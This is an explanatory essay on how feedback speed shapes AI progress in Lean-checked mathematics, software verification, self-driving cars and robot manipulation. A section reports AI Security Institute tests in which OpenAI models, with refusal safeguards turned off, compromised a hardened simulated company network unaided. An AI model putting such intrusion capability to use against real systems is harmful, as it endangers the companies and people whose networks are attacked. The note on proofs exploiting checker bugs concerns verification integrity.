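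The kernel can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Two lines of Lean code appear to express the theorem, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the coded statement is false. Lean accepts it as well formed but would reject any attempt to prove it.

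Buzzard lists four things to establish before trusting a proof written by AI. The formal statement has to match the intended theorem, the code has to compile, it has to prove that statement and no other, and it must not exploit a bug in the checker. Lean's proof checker had such a bug, which its developers described in August 2026.

### From April to October 2026

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported in April 2026 that AI was producing publishable mathematics, but that no single result was a "world-beating breakthrough". In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried others without success and had solved none of the seven Millennium Prize problems "(yet)". Each of those carried a prize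 of a million dollars.

OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August. The company reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that by 21 September the model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, along with more than 100 other long-standing problems. On 6 October OpenAI released a much larger batch of results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) put the number at 372 in *The Mathocalypse*.

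OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computing equivalent to roughly three hours of "thinking" by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. If each result answers one problem, about one attempt in eleven succeeded. A laboratory can tolerate that failure rate when it can run the attempts in parallel and a typical success takes hours.

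### The Unique Games Conjecture

The best-known result in the October release concerns puzzles called unique games. Each puzzle has many variables, which can take any of *k* values, and rules that link pairs of variables so that choosing a value for one fixes the value of the other. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that for any small positive numbers ε and δ, there is a *k* for which it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some choice of values satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the rules from puzzles where no choice satisfies more than a fraction δ. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem.

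OpenAI's model proved the conjecture. The proof implies that for many practical problems, the standard approximate methods are already the best fast methods possible, unless NP-hard problems can also be solved quickly. One example is Max Cut, the problem of splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% as many links between the groups as the best possible split, and guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

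The paper is dated 23 September, and it had a Lean certificate by 7 October. Human checking was slower. Aaronson wrote on 7 October that apparently almost none of the new proofs had been understood by anyone yet. His wife Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, told him that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. She found that the proof rests on a completely new construction and that many of the citations were irrelevant or confusing.

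### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Three weeks later, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which much of complexity theory had relied on. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of values for *n* yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed number *c* above zero.

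Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, sets out OpenAI's result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving aside a factor that grows much more slowly, the new algorithm takes

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, where the O allows for a constant multiplier. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every fixed *c*, and the hypothesis is false.

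OpenAI announced the refutation on 26 October with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic posted its own the next day. Its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The model produced 14 million tokens (roughly ten million words), and Anthropic had a formal Lean version and a readable paper eleven days later. By 28 October the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. Fortnow had not checked the proof himself but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast". A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) presented a still simpler argument.

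The theorem is true and important, but the algorithm is useless for real problems such as scheduling. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant, the fraction in the exponent is still about 0.66 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits. Using the paper's own settings, Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the faster version improves on trying every combination only when the variables and clauses number at least 2^131071, which is more than any computer could store. He also checked the Lean statement and found it correct. Fortnow adds that the theorem gives nothing new for other famous problems such as the travelling salesman.

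### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are spread out. Some zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the others have real part exactly ½, which would mean the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, found with Claude, that also covers a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. According to press coverage collected in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the proof took months of expert-guided work, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no readable paper, because the written versions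 ran to more than 250,000 pages, which a referee reading fifty pages a day would need almost 14 years to read once.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct the next day, after making all four of Buzzard's checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, so checking the statement was the easy part. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming ordinary set theory is sound. The volunteers ran the checks on an exported copy so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

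Compiling the files and running the slower checkers took most of that day. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the fastest independent checker took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80. Lean's kernel uses one thread and was still running when he last updated the page that evening.

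On 25 November colleagues of Alpöge's posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein had finished checking it by the next day, including a five-hour run in which six kernels accepted it (Rubinstein 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). People will need much longer to understand the argument. Rubinstein's guide for mathematicians, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen assumptions that it did not fully prove.

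### What Lean leaves unchecked

Even in mathematics, people have to check some things themselves. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, and about 45% came with Lean code. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code stated the main theorem in these cases. Buzzard wrote in November that for many of the papers nobody had yet made all four checks, although he had no reason to expect failures.

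A theorem's formal statement can also be hard to check. Another AI company, Axiom, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the crucial ones carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

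The Unique Games paper shows how uneven the resulting skill can be. In it, OpenAI's model solved a problem that experts had failed to solve for two decades, but cited earlier work badly. Lean can check the proof, but not whether a citation is relevant or an explanation is clear. Most jobs consist largely of work that can't be checked this way, so the mathematical results are weak evidence that AI can run a business or choose a good research question. How far skill at checkable problems transfers to other work is disputed.

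Some evidence weighs against drawing the line too sharply. More than half of OpenAI's papers came without Lean code, and by 12 November the company had retracted only three of them, because of a sign error. The model can evidently do a lot of sound reasoning without a formal check on each result. But few people had read the papers closely, so more errors may remain undetected. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes a warning in OpenAI's repository that some of the results without a formal version "could have issues".

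### Proving that software is safe

Programmers have long had quick feedback, since a test suite often runs in seconds or minutes. But tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try, and attackers look for the others. Formal verification closes that gap by proving that a program has a given property for every input, but it has been too laborious for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

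In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. A library is a package of code that other programs reuse, so a flaw in one can affect many products. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that would have made the property false. Anthropic did the work with the company Theorem.

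The comparison with seL4 is loose, because the seL4 team proved that the whole kernel behaves as its specification says, whereas many security properties are much narrower. For instance, one of the new proofs shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error if they run on a single thread and the input stays below a set size. Someone also has to choose which property to prove, and a library with no memory errors can still do the wrong thing. Even so, finding enough specialists to write such proofs by hand for 123 libraries would have been hard, and a proof checker can confirm AI-written proofs without anyone having to trust the AI.

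### Breaking into a simulated company

Breaking into computers also gives fast feedback. An attempt either succeeds or fails, and the system usually responds within seconds. A tester can reset a simulated network and run many copies of it at once, much as DeepMind did with chess games.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced AI models on simulated computer networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which it published on 1 December 2026, reports that both of these OpenAI models compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The network was hardened and the institute had not planted a way in, so the models had to do original security research. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. Only that April, the institute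 had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to beat a small, weakly defended network.

The conditions favoured the models. The institute had turned off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. In a real company, a failed attempt can alert the security team, who may then shut the intruder out, so an attacker cannot retry as freely as on a test network. The results do not show how much difference that would make. The institute still considers the results support for OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk, the top level on the company's scale.

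So at least one dangerous skill has improved about as quickly as mathematics, and any protection has to come from something other than slow feedback, such as safeguards, access controls and alert defenders. Defenders can use the same fast feedback to find and repair flaws, as Claude did in the 123 libraries. But a repair protects a company only once it has installed the new version, and many companies take weeks or months because they first have to check that the update won't break anything.

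## Self-driving cars

Unlike AlphaZero, which could lose millions of practice games without hurting anyone, a self-driving car has to get much of its practice on public roads, where one mistake can kill. Its developers must therefore decide how much driving to allow before they know how well the car drives.

### How a robotaxi gets better

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Its cars record what their sensors detect and what the software decides. Engineers search the records for failures, such as crashes, near misses and times when a car got stuck and signaled for help. They retrain or rewrite the software, test the new version on recorded and simulated traffic, and send it to the fleet. If the results are good, the company adds cars or extends the service to more streets or worse weather. The cars then encounter new situations, and the engineers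 repeat the process.

Some of those situations are hard to predict. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, describes how Waymo cars crowded into a parking lot one night and kept honking at one another. Testing a single car would not have revealed this problem.

In the essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say this loop took two decades because of safety. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a company's software causes one serious crash per million miles. A thousand cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would cause fifty such crashes a year, which no regulator would accept. Ten cars would cause one every two years. The smaller fleet puts fewer people at risk, but its engineers learn very slowly about the failures that cause serious crashes.

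A serious safety failure can end a robotaxi business. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) recounts how a robotaxi from Cruise, a Waymo rival, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit in 2023. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business the next year.

### How many miles would prove a car safe?

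In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 American traffic death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Start with the easiest case, in which the test cars kill nobody. If the chance of a death in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. The testers want n to be so large that cars as deadly as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of getting through it by luck:

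(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

If test cars drive n miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on the death rate per mile, F, is about 3/n. This is because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for a tiny F, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would therefore take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

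That would show only that the cars are no worse than people. To show that they are better, testers have to distinguish two death rates that may be close together, and the number of deaths varies by chance. The formula is

n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))²

where h is the human death rate per mile and r is the cars' true rate. The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly passing the cars to 5%, and the 0.842 gives cars that really are safer an 80% chance of passing. If the cars are 20% safer, n is about 11 billion miles. Over that distance human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the cars about 99. The gap of 25 is two and a half times the typical chance variation of about 10, which is just enough. If the cars are only 5% safer, the requirement is 215 billion miles.

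Injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so testers need fewer miles to measure them:

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No worse than people, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Better than people, if truly 20% better | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

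Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe through test driving alone before selling rides. They recommended simulation, pilot services, and rules that change as evidence comes in.

RAND's hundred-car fleet now looks small. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo drives about 50 million miles a quarter, so it covers 275 million miles in about 16 months. Large improvements are easier to detect than small ones. If Waymo's cars prevented four deaths in five, detecting the improvement would take about 580 million miles, by an exact calculation on RAND's benchmark. At that pace, Waymo would reach this total in 2028, but detecting a 20% improvement would take more than fifty years.

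### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 58 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while its own cars were in 3. Its cars were in 183 crashes with any reported injury, 82% fewer than the estimated 1,024 for human drivers. These counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

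Waymo did the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the work. Its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. People don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for them, which noticeably improves its result. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would fall to about 74%, which is still large. The serious-injury comparison doesn't use the correction. In a separate study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers.

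The comparison covers only surface streets, in cities with hardly any snow. It also compares Waymo with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so the gap between Waymo and a sober, attentive driver would be smaller. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

This success makes the next improvement harder to measure. Three serious crashes in 271 million miles is one per 90 million, or roughly one every five months at the fleet's pace. Waymo would have to wait years for serious crashes to show whether a software change had helped. It pools the miles from all its software versions because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to compare. The record is therefore good evidence about how Waymo develops software, but weaker evidence about the version now on the road.

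Engineers need to learn from events that happen more often than deaths. California publishes quarterly figures on such events. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) reports 201 collisions from July to September, counting even the slightest contact, and 161,824 stops at which remote staff helped a car. Collisions fell to 6 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters on record, while stops with remote help stayed flat at 4.9 per thousand miles. Engineers can learn from these events every day, but nobody knows how closely a drop in minor collisions tracks a drop in deaths.

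### Has the loop sped up?

Once a service is safe enough to expand, its growth might sustain itself, since more cars expose more failures, and fixing them allows more cars. Waymo's mileage is a test of this. Waymo (2023) announced its first million driverless miles early that year. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) counted 7.1 million by October. Later totals come from CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), its 2026 article *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update*, and Waymo itself.

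| Up to | Total driverless miles | Average per month since the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2023 | 1 million | – |
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | 0.7 million |
| September 2025 | 127 million | 5 million |
| December 2025 | 170 million | 14 million |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 17 million |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 17 million |

Waymo's monthly driving grew more than twentyfold in three years, then levelled off in the first half of 2026. Its total had passed 300 million autonomous miles by late October, according to Fraga (2026) in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*.

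Growth in Waymo's weekly rides has also slowed. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that they rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggested that they would likely reach a million by early 2026 if that rate continued. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports just over 400,000 in February 2026. In November the figure was just over half a million. Rides had been doubling about every five months, but doubling now takes well over a year.

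Weak demand or a shortage of money, rather than slow feedback, may be what limits Waymo's expansion. Nearly half of its miles in California last quarter carried no passenger, which may mean that it has more cars than its customers need. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion that quarter, and losses at that rate may leave the company short of funds before it runs out of places to expand.

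Waymo's crash figures don't show faster learning either. Kusano and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo in 2023, against 2.80 for human drivers, a reduction of 85%. Waymo has now driven almost forty times as many miles, and the reduction is 82%. The two benchmarks differ in detail, but Waymo seems to have used what it learned to expand to more places at about the same level of safety.

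The clearest acceleration is in opening new cities. Waymo served six metropolitan areas in February and 15 cities by the end of October. In early September it was gradually admitting riders in San Diego and Tampa (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and six weeks later it announced that anyone there could hail a car (Waymo 2026, *From the road*). In October it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Each new city still begins with steps done in order, but Waymo can take many cities through them in parallel. In Germany, for example, it plans to map the streets and then test with specialist drivers at the wheel (AFP 2026, *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany*).

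Feedback has been much slower on freeways. Waymo began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025, after years of testing. In May 2026 it stopped them nationwide because of incidents at construction zones, changed its software and procedures, and gradually resumed the trips from late July. According to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, the cars kept entering active construction zones. On 11 November the department called them an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere. It therefore took about six months to find out that the fix had not worked.

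The ban is also a case where slow expansion protected people. The failures were visible and happened a few at a time, and a regulator had the power to take the cars off the road.

### Fleets, simulators and world models

Developers have three main ways to get more feedback without waiting longer. The simplest is to share data across a fleet, so that one car's mistake leads to a correction in all of them. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, drove 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Waymo's fleet now covers that distance in under three days, which greatly shortens the wait for rare events. But the company needs permission to run a large fleet before it has the evidence that only a large fleet can provide. Driving in Phoenix also doesn't show how the cars handle snow.

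Tesla has taken this approach furthest. Its customers' cars drive themselves while the owner watches the road, and by 2025 they had covered billions of miles. That year Tesla opened a small robotaxi service in Austin, at first with an employee in the passenger seat. Supervised miles are useful for training, but they can't show how often a car would crash on its own, because the owner steps in first. If the number of miles were the bottleneck, Tesla should have had a large driverless service long before Waymo did. The comparison is imperfect because Waymo's cars also rely on laser sensors and detailed maps.

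Simulation lets engineers test dangerous situations without endangering anyone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Engineers can rerun such a test on each new version of the software, so they don't have to wait for a fatal crash to learn whether an update made things worse. The test is limited because people caused these crashes, and a set of human crashes would probably not include a car driving into a closed construction site.

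A learned world model is a newer kind of simulator, a neural network trained on recorded drives to predict what a car's sensors would detect next, depending on what the car does. Engineers can use one to add heavy snow, or a child running out, to a street that the fleet has recorded only in sunshine, without building the scene by hand. But the network is least reliable in situations that rarely appear in the recordings, which are the ones engineers most need to test.

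Engineers can investigate and fix a failure in simulation straight away, but a success there is informative only if the real street would have behaved the same way, and checking that takes real driving. Kelly made the same point about computer models of cells.

### Learning to drive and proving it

Some critics attribute all this delay to poor learning methods. They argue that if a teenager needs only about 20 hours to learn to drive, the roads provide enough feedback for a good enough learner. The teenager has also spent 16 years watching how people and objects move, but an AI system might learn the same things from enormous amounts of video, so this earlier experience is a weak objection to the critics' argument.

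The freeway ban supports the critics. Most people understand without special practice that a row of cones means the lane is closed, and a system that generalised as well would probably not have needed a second attempt. Most of the two decades also passed before Waymo's first million driverless miles, when the software was not yet good enough to drive alone, and a better learner could have saved many of those years.

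It would not have shortened RAND's calculation, because the formula does not depend on how the driver learned. A teenager can get a licence after a short test because examiners can assume that she resembles millions of earlier drivers, whose crash rates insurers know well, but a new kind of software has no such predecessors. The public also expects more of the software than of a person. Nusca quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, as saying that a self-driving car has "gotta be magnitudes safer" than a human driver.

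Society can choose how much proof of safety to require. California let Waymo's driverless cars cover about 150 million miles by June 2026, before there was enough data to say much about deaths. It relied on injury figures, the company's own safety reviews and the power to stop the service. Waymo cites another RAND study, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than people could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Requiring less proof brings real-world feedback sooner, but a bad software update can put the same flaw in every car in the fleet, whereas a teenager licensed too early endangers only the people nearby.

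## Robots that handle objects

A robot that folds laundry badly may ruin a towel, but it rarely endangers anyone, so its developers can let it practise much more freely than a self-driving car. However, they lack examples for it to learn from.

### Why text was easier

Robots have no public stock of training data comparable to the text available for language models, as Potter (2026) points out in *How to Train Your Robot*. A language model can learn by predicting what comes next in a passage, so almost every web page can serve as training data. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Epoch AI has estimated the stock of good, accessible text at around 300 trillion tokens.

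A robot's training example has to pair the camera images and joint positions at one moment with the arm's next movement, which the model learns to predict. People make such movements all day without recording them. A cooking video shows the cook's hands, but not the angle of each joint or how hard the fingers pressed.

### Ways to record movement

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records data from its cameras and joints. The recordings match what the robot's own body can do, but each operator needs a robot and often can't feel what the robot is touching. Potter believes only a fraction of the recordings end up being useful. A start-up profiled by the investor Y Combinator says each robot costs $40,000 or more and that teams of 5 to 20 people record hundreds of demonstrations a day. The start-up sells an alternative to teleoperation, so it has a reason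 to stress the expense.

*Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to record demonstrations without a robot. A person does the task with hand-held grippers that carry cameras, and a robot with similar grippers can learn from the recording. An online essay, *Twenty Thousand Hours Without a Robot*, prices the parts for one wearable recording rig at about $600, roughly a hundredth of the cost of a teleoperation station.

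Ordinary video of people working is even cheaper. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, pays people to film themselves doing chores and jobs. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that these people were uploading 30 minutes of video every second, including poor and duplicate clips that the company later filtered out. Figure had paid them $15 million in four months. If the upload rate was never higher, that is at least $3 per hour of uploaded video.

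Simulated practice requires mainly computing power. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a controller for balance and whole-body movement that learned in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once. Even if each ran no faster than real life, together they would produce almost 23 years of practice every hour.

Robots can also record their own work, including their mistakes. Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort parcels for paying customers, gathered 22 years of data this way in four years, but its robots learned mostly about parcels.

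### Goldberg's 100,000 years

The best-known estimate of the shortage comes from *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, a *Science Robotics* editorial by the roboticist Ken Goldberg (2025). Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of experience, which many robots and people had collected in under a year. At one year of data per year, collecting a robot dataset of equal size would take 100,000 years.

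The first figure is easy to check. Potter notes that the biggest models learn from tens of trillions of tokens. Twenty trillion tokens are about 15 trillion words. Someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would need about 119,000 years to read them.

The second figure is really an amount of experience, and the wait depends on how many robots collect it. Folding a towel takes minutes, and no robot needs another's result before it starts, so nearly all of this work can run in parallel. Goldberg's total is about 876 million hours. If each robot records ten usable hours a day, the calendar time is:

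| Data needed | One robot | 1,000 robots | 100,000 robots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million hours | 274 years | 100 days | 1 day |
| 100 million hours | 27,000 years | 27 years | 100 days |
| 876 million hours (Goldberg's total) | 240,000 years | 240 years | 2.4 years |

At $40,000 each, 100,000 robots would cost $4 billion, and paying operators $20 an hour to collect Goldberg's total amount of data would add about $17.5 billion. That would buy the data in a few years. Getting enough variety is harder. A hundred thousand robots folding the same towels on the same tables would teach a model little more than a hundred would. Goldberg notes that most industrial robots are useless as a source of data because they repeat the same weld or spray all day.

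Data collection has already sped up greatly. By October 2026, more than 90,000 people a week were contributing to Figure's collection, which was growing by about 35 minutes of video per second, according to *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026). At that pace, collecting 100,000 years of video would take 48 years, and Figure says it is on a path to collect a hundred times as much. Goldberg would object that video doesn't record motor commands. He wrote that nobody was likely to recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional video in the foreseeable future.

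A robot also probably doesn't need as much data as a chatbot. A language model learns law, history and dozens of languages, none of which a robot needs to make a bed. Many robot models also start from a vision-language model that already recognises beds and understands instructions. A twenty-year-old has been awake for about 117,000 hours, or 13 years, and can make a bed in an unfamiliar house. But robots learn much less from each hour than people do, so a better guide to how much data they need is how their performance has improved as developers added data.

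### Results in unfamiliar places

The most thorough test comes from *GE-Act 2.0* (AgiBot Research Team, 2026). AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, trained four versions of a model on 300 to 30,000 hours of robot recordings and tested each on 100 short tasks, such as pouring, stacking and closing a drawer. The rooms, lighting and objects were new to the model, and it had no extra training for the test.

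| Hours of recordings | Average success |
| --- | --- |
| 300 | 17.1% |
| 1,200 | 22.6% |
| 5,000 | 27.3% |
| 30,000 | 44.1% |

A second robot supplied less than 2% of the recordings but improved from 13.4% to 31.1%. Much of what the model learned on one robot therefore carried over to another.

Progress was uneven across tasks. The robots failed all 240 attempts to open or close a zip, and only 16.4 hours of the recordings involved zips. In a group of tasks called "straighten", the main robot never succeeded with 300, 1,200 or 5,000 hours of data, but succeeded 30% of the time with 30,000. The first three results would have suggested that more data did not help, so repeated failure is weak evidence that robots will remain unable to do a task.

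AgiBot's figures give a rough estimate of how much more data such a robot needs. In the largest model, skills with ten times the hours of recordings had about seven times the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). If adding data had the same effect, average success would reach 90% at roughly 540,000 hours. But when AgiBot enlarged the whole collection, each tenfold increase only about doubled the odds, and on that trend 90% would take on the order of 100 million hours. The first estimate is probably too low, because skills with many recordings may also be the easy ones. The second may be too high, because all four models shared the same earlier training, which would narrow the differences between them. At ten hours a day, 100,000 robots could record 100 million hours in 100 days.

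Xiaomi's robotics team collected more than 100,000 hours of data with hand-held grippers, and its paper *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) measures the effect of using up to 20,000 of those hours. On four household tasks in unfamiliar surroundings, success rose from 26% without gripper data to 53% with 2,500 hours and 75% with 20,000. The last doubling, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours, added only six percentage points. The robots had practised these tasks elsewhere, and every version also learned from recordings made on robots.

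The same model did much worse on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark that includes precise movements, long tasks and memory. Xiaomi ran the test itself and reported an average success rate of 14%, the highest of the ten models it compared. The model's success at four familiar chores was evidently a poor guide to its general skill.

In September 2026 Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that its robots had never entered. The robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed or fold towels. They completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a model without the video training (Salvador's *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (2026)). The Chinese outlet 爱范儿 counted 237 successes in 420 trials and says the evaluation was blind (*机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026)).

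腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, with no partial credit, and that a single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. It also explains that Figure had already trained the robots on these three chores in other places, so only the homes and objects were new. Moving from 9% to 56% in unfamiliar homes is generalisation of a kind, so some of Figure's rivals go too far when they deny that the model generalises at all, as the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports. But the test cannot show whether the robots could do a fourth chore.

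It does weaken Goldberg's objection to video, because both models had the same task-specific robot data and only the human video differed. Video may be useful only in large amounts, since *UniWAM* (2026) found that the differences between human and robot bodies hindered learning in small datasets, while human recordings appeared to help in large ones. Physical Intelligence, which makes models for many kinds of robot, found that its models began to learn from human video as their robot data became more varied.

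Several teams report that prediction error falls in a regular way as training data grows. NVIDIA found that each tenfold increase in human video lowered its model's error by about the same amount (R² of 0.9983, where 1 is a perfect fit), and that robots' performance improved as the error fell. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) reports a similar trend between 200 and 3,000 hours of robot data. Companies can therefore predict what more data will achieve, but each equal reduction in error requires ten times as much data as the last.

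Robots have the highest success rates on simple tasks. The company Generalist trained its GEN-1 model on more than 500,000 hours of data and raised average success on several simple tasks from 64% to 99%, according to 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*. Its successor, GEN-1.5, can attempt a new task without further training after one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. Generalist compares this to reminding the model of something it almost knows how to do.

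These rates fall quickly when a job has many parts. If failures are independent, a robot that succeeds at each chore 56% of the time will complete three chores in a row 18% of the time. Even at 99% per step, it will complete fifty steps only 61% of the time, unless it can notice and correct its errors.

### Friction, contact and cloth

Developers need these recordings because simulated practice does not carry over well to handling real objects. It does carry over well for walking, flying and even backflips, as Goldberg notes. Handling objects is harder to simulate because the result depends on exactly where surfaces touch, how they slip and how they bend. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

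Friction shows how a small error becomes a failure. Two fingers can hold an object of weight W only if each presses with a force of at least

N = W / 2μ

where μ is the coefficient of friction, a number describing how well the surfaces grip. A glass weighing 3 newtons (about 300 grams) needs 3 newtons from each finger if μ is 0.5. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.25, it needs 6. A robot that learned in simulation to squeeze with 4 newtons will hold the dry glass and drop the wet one, although the two look almost the same on camera. Cloth is worse, because it has no fixed shape and every fold changes where it touches itself.

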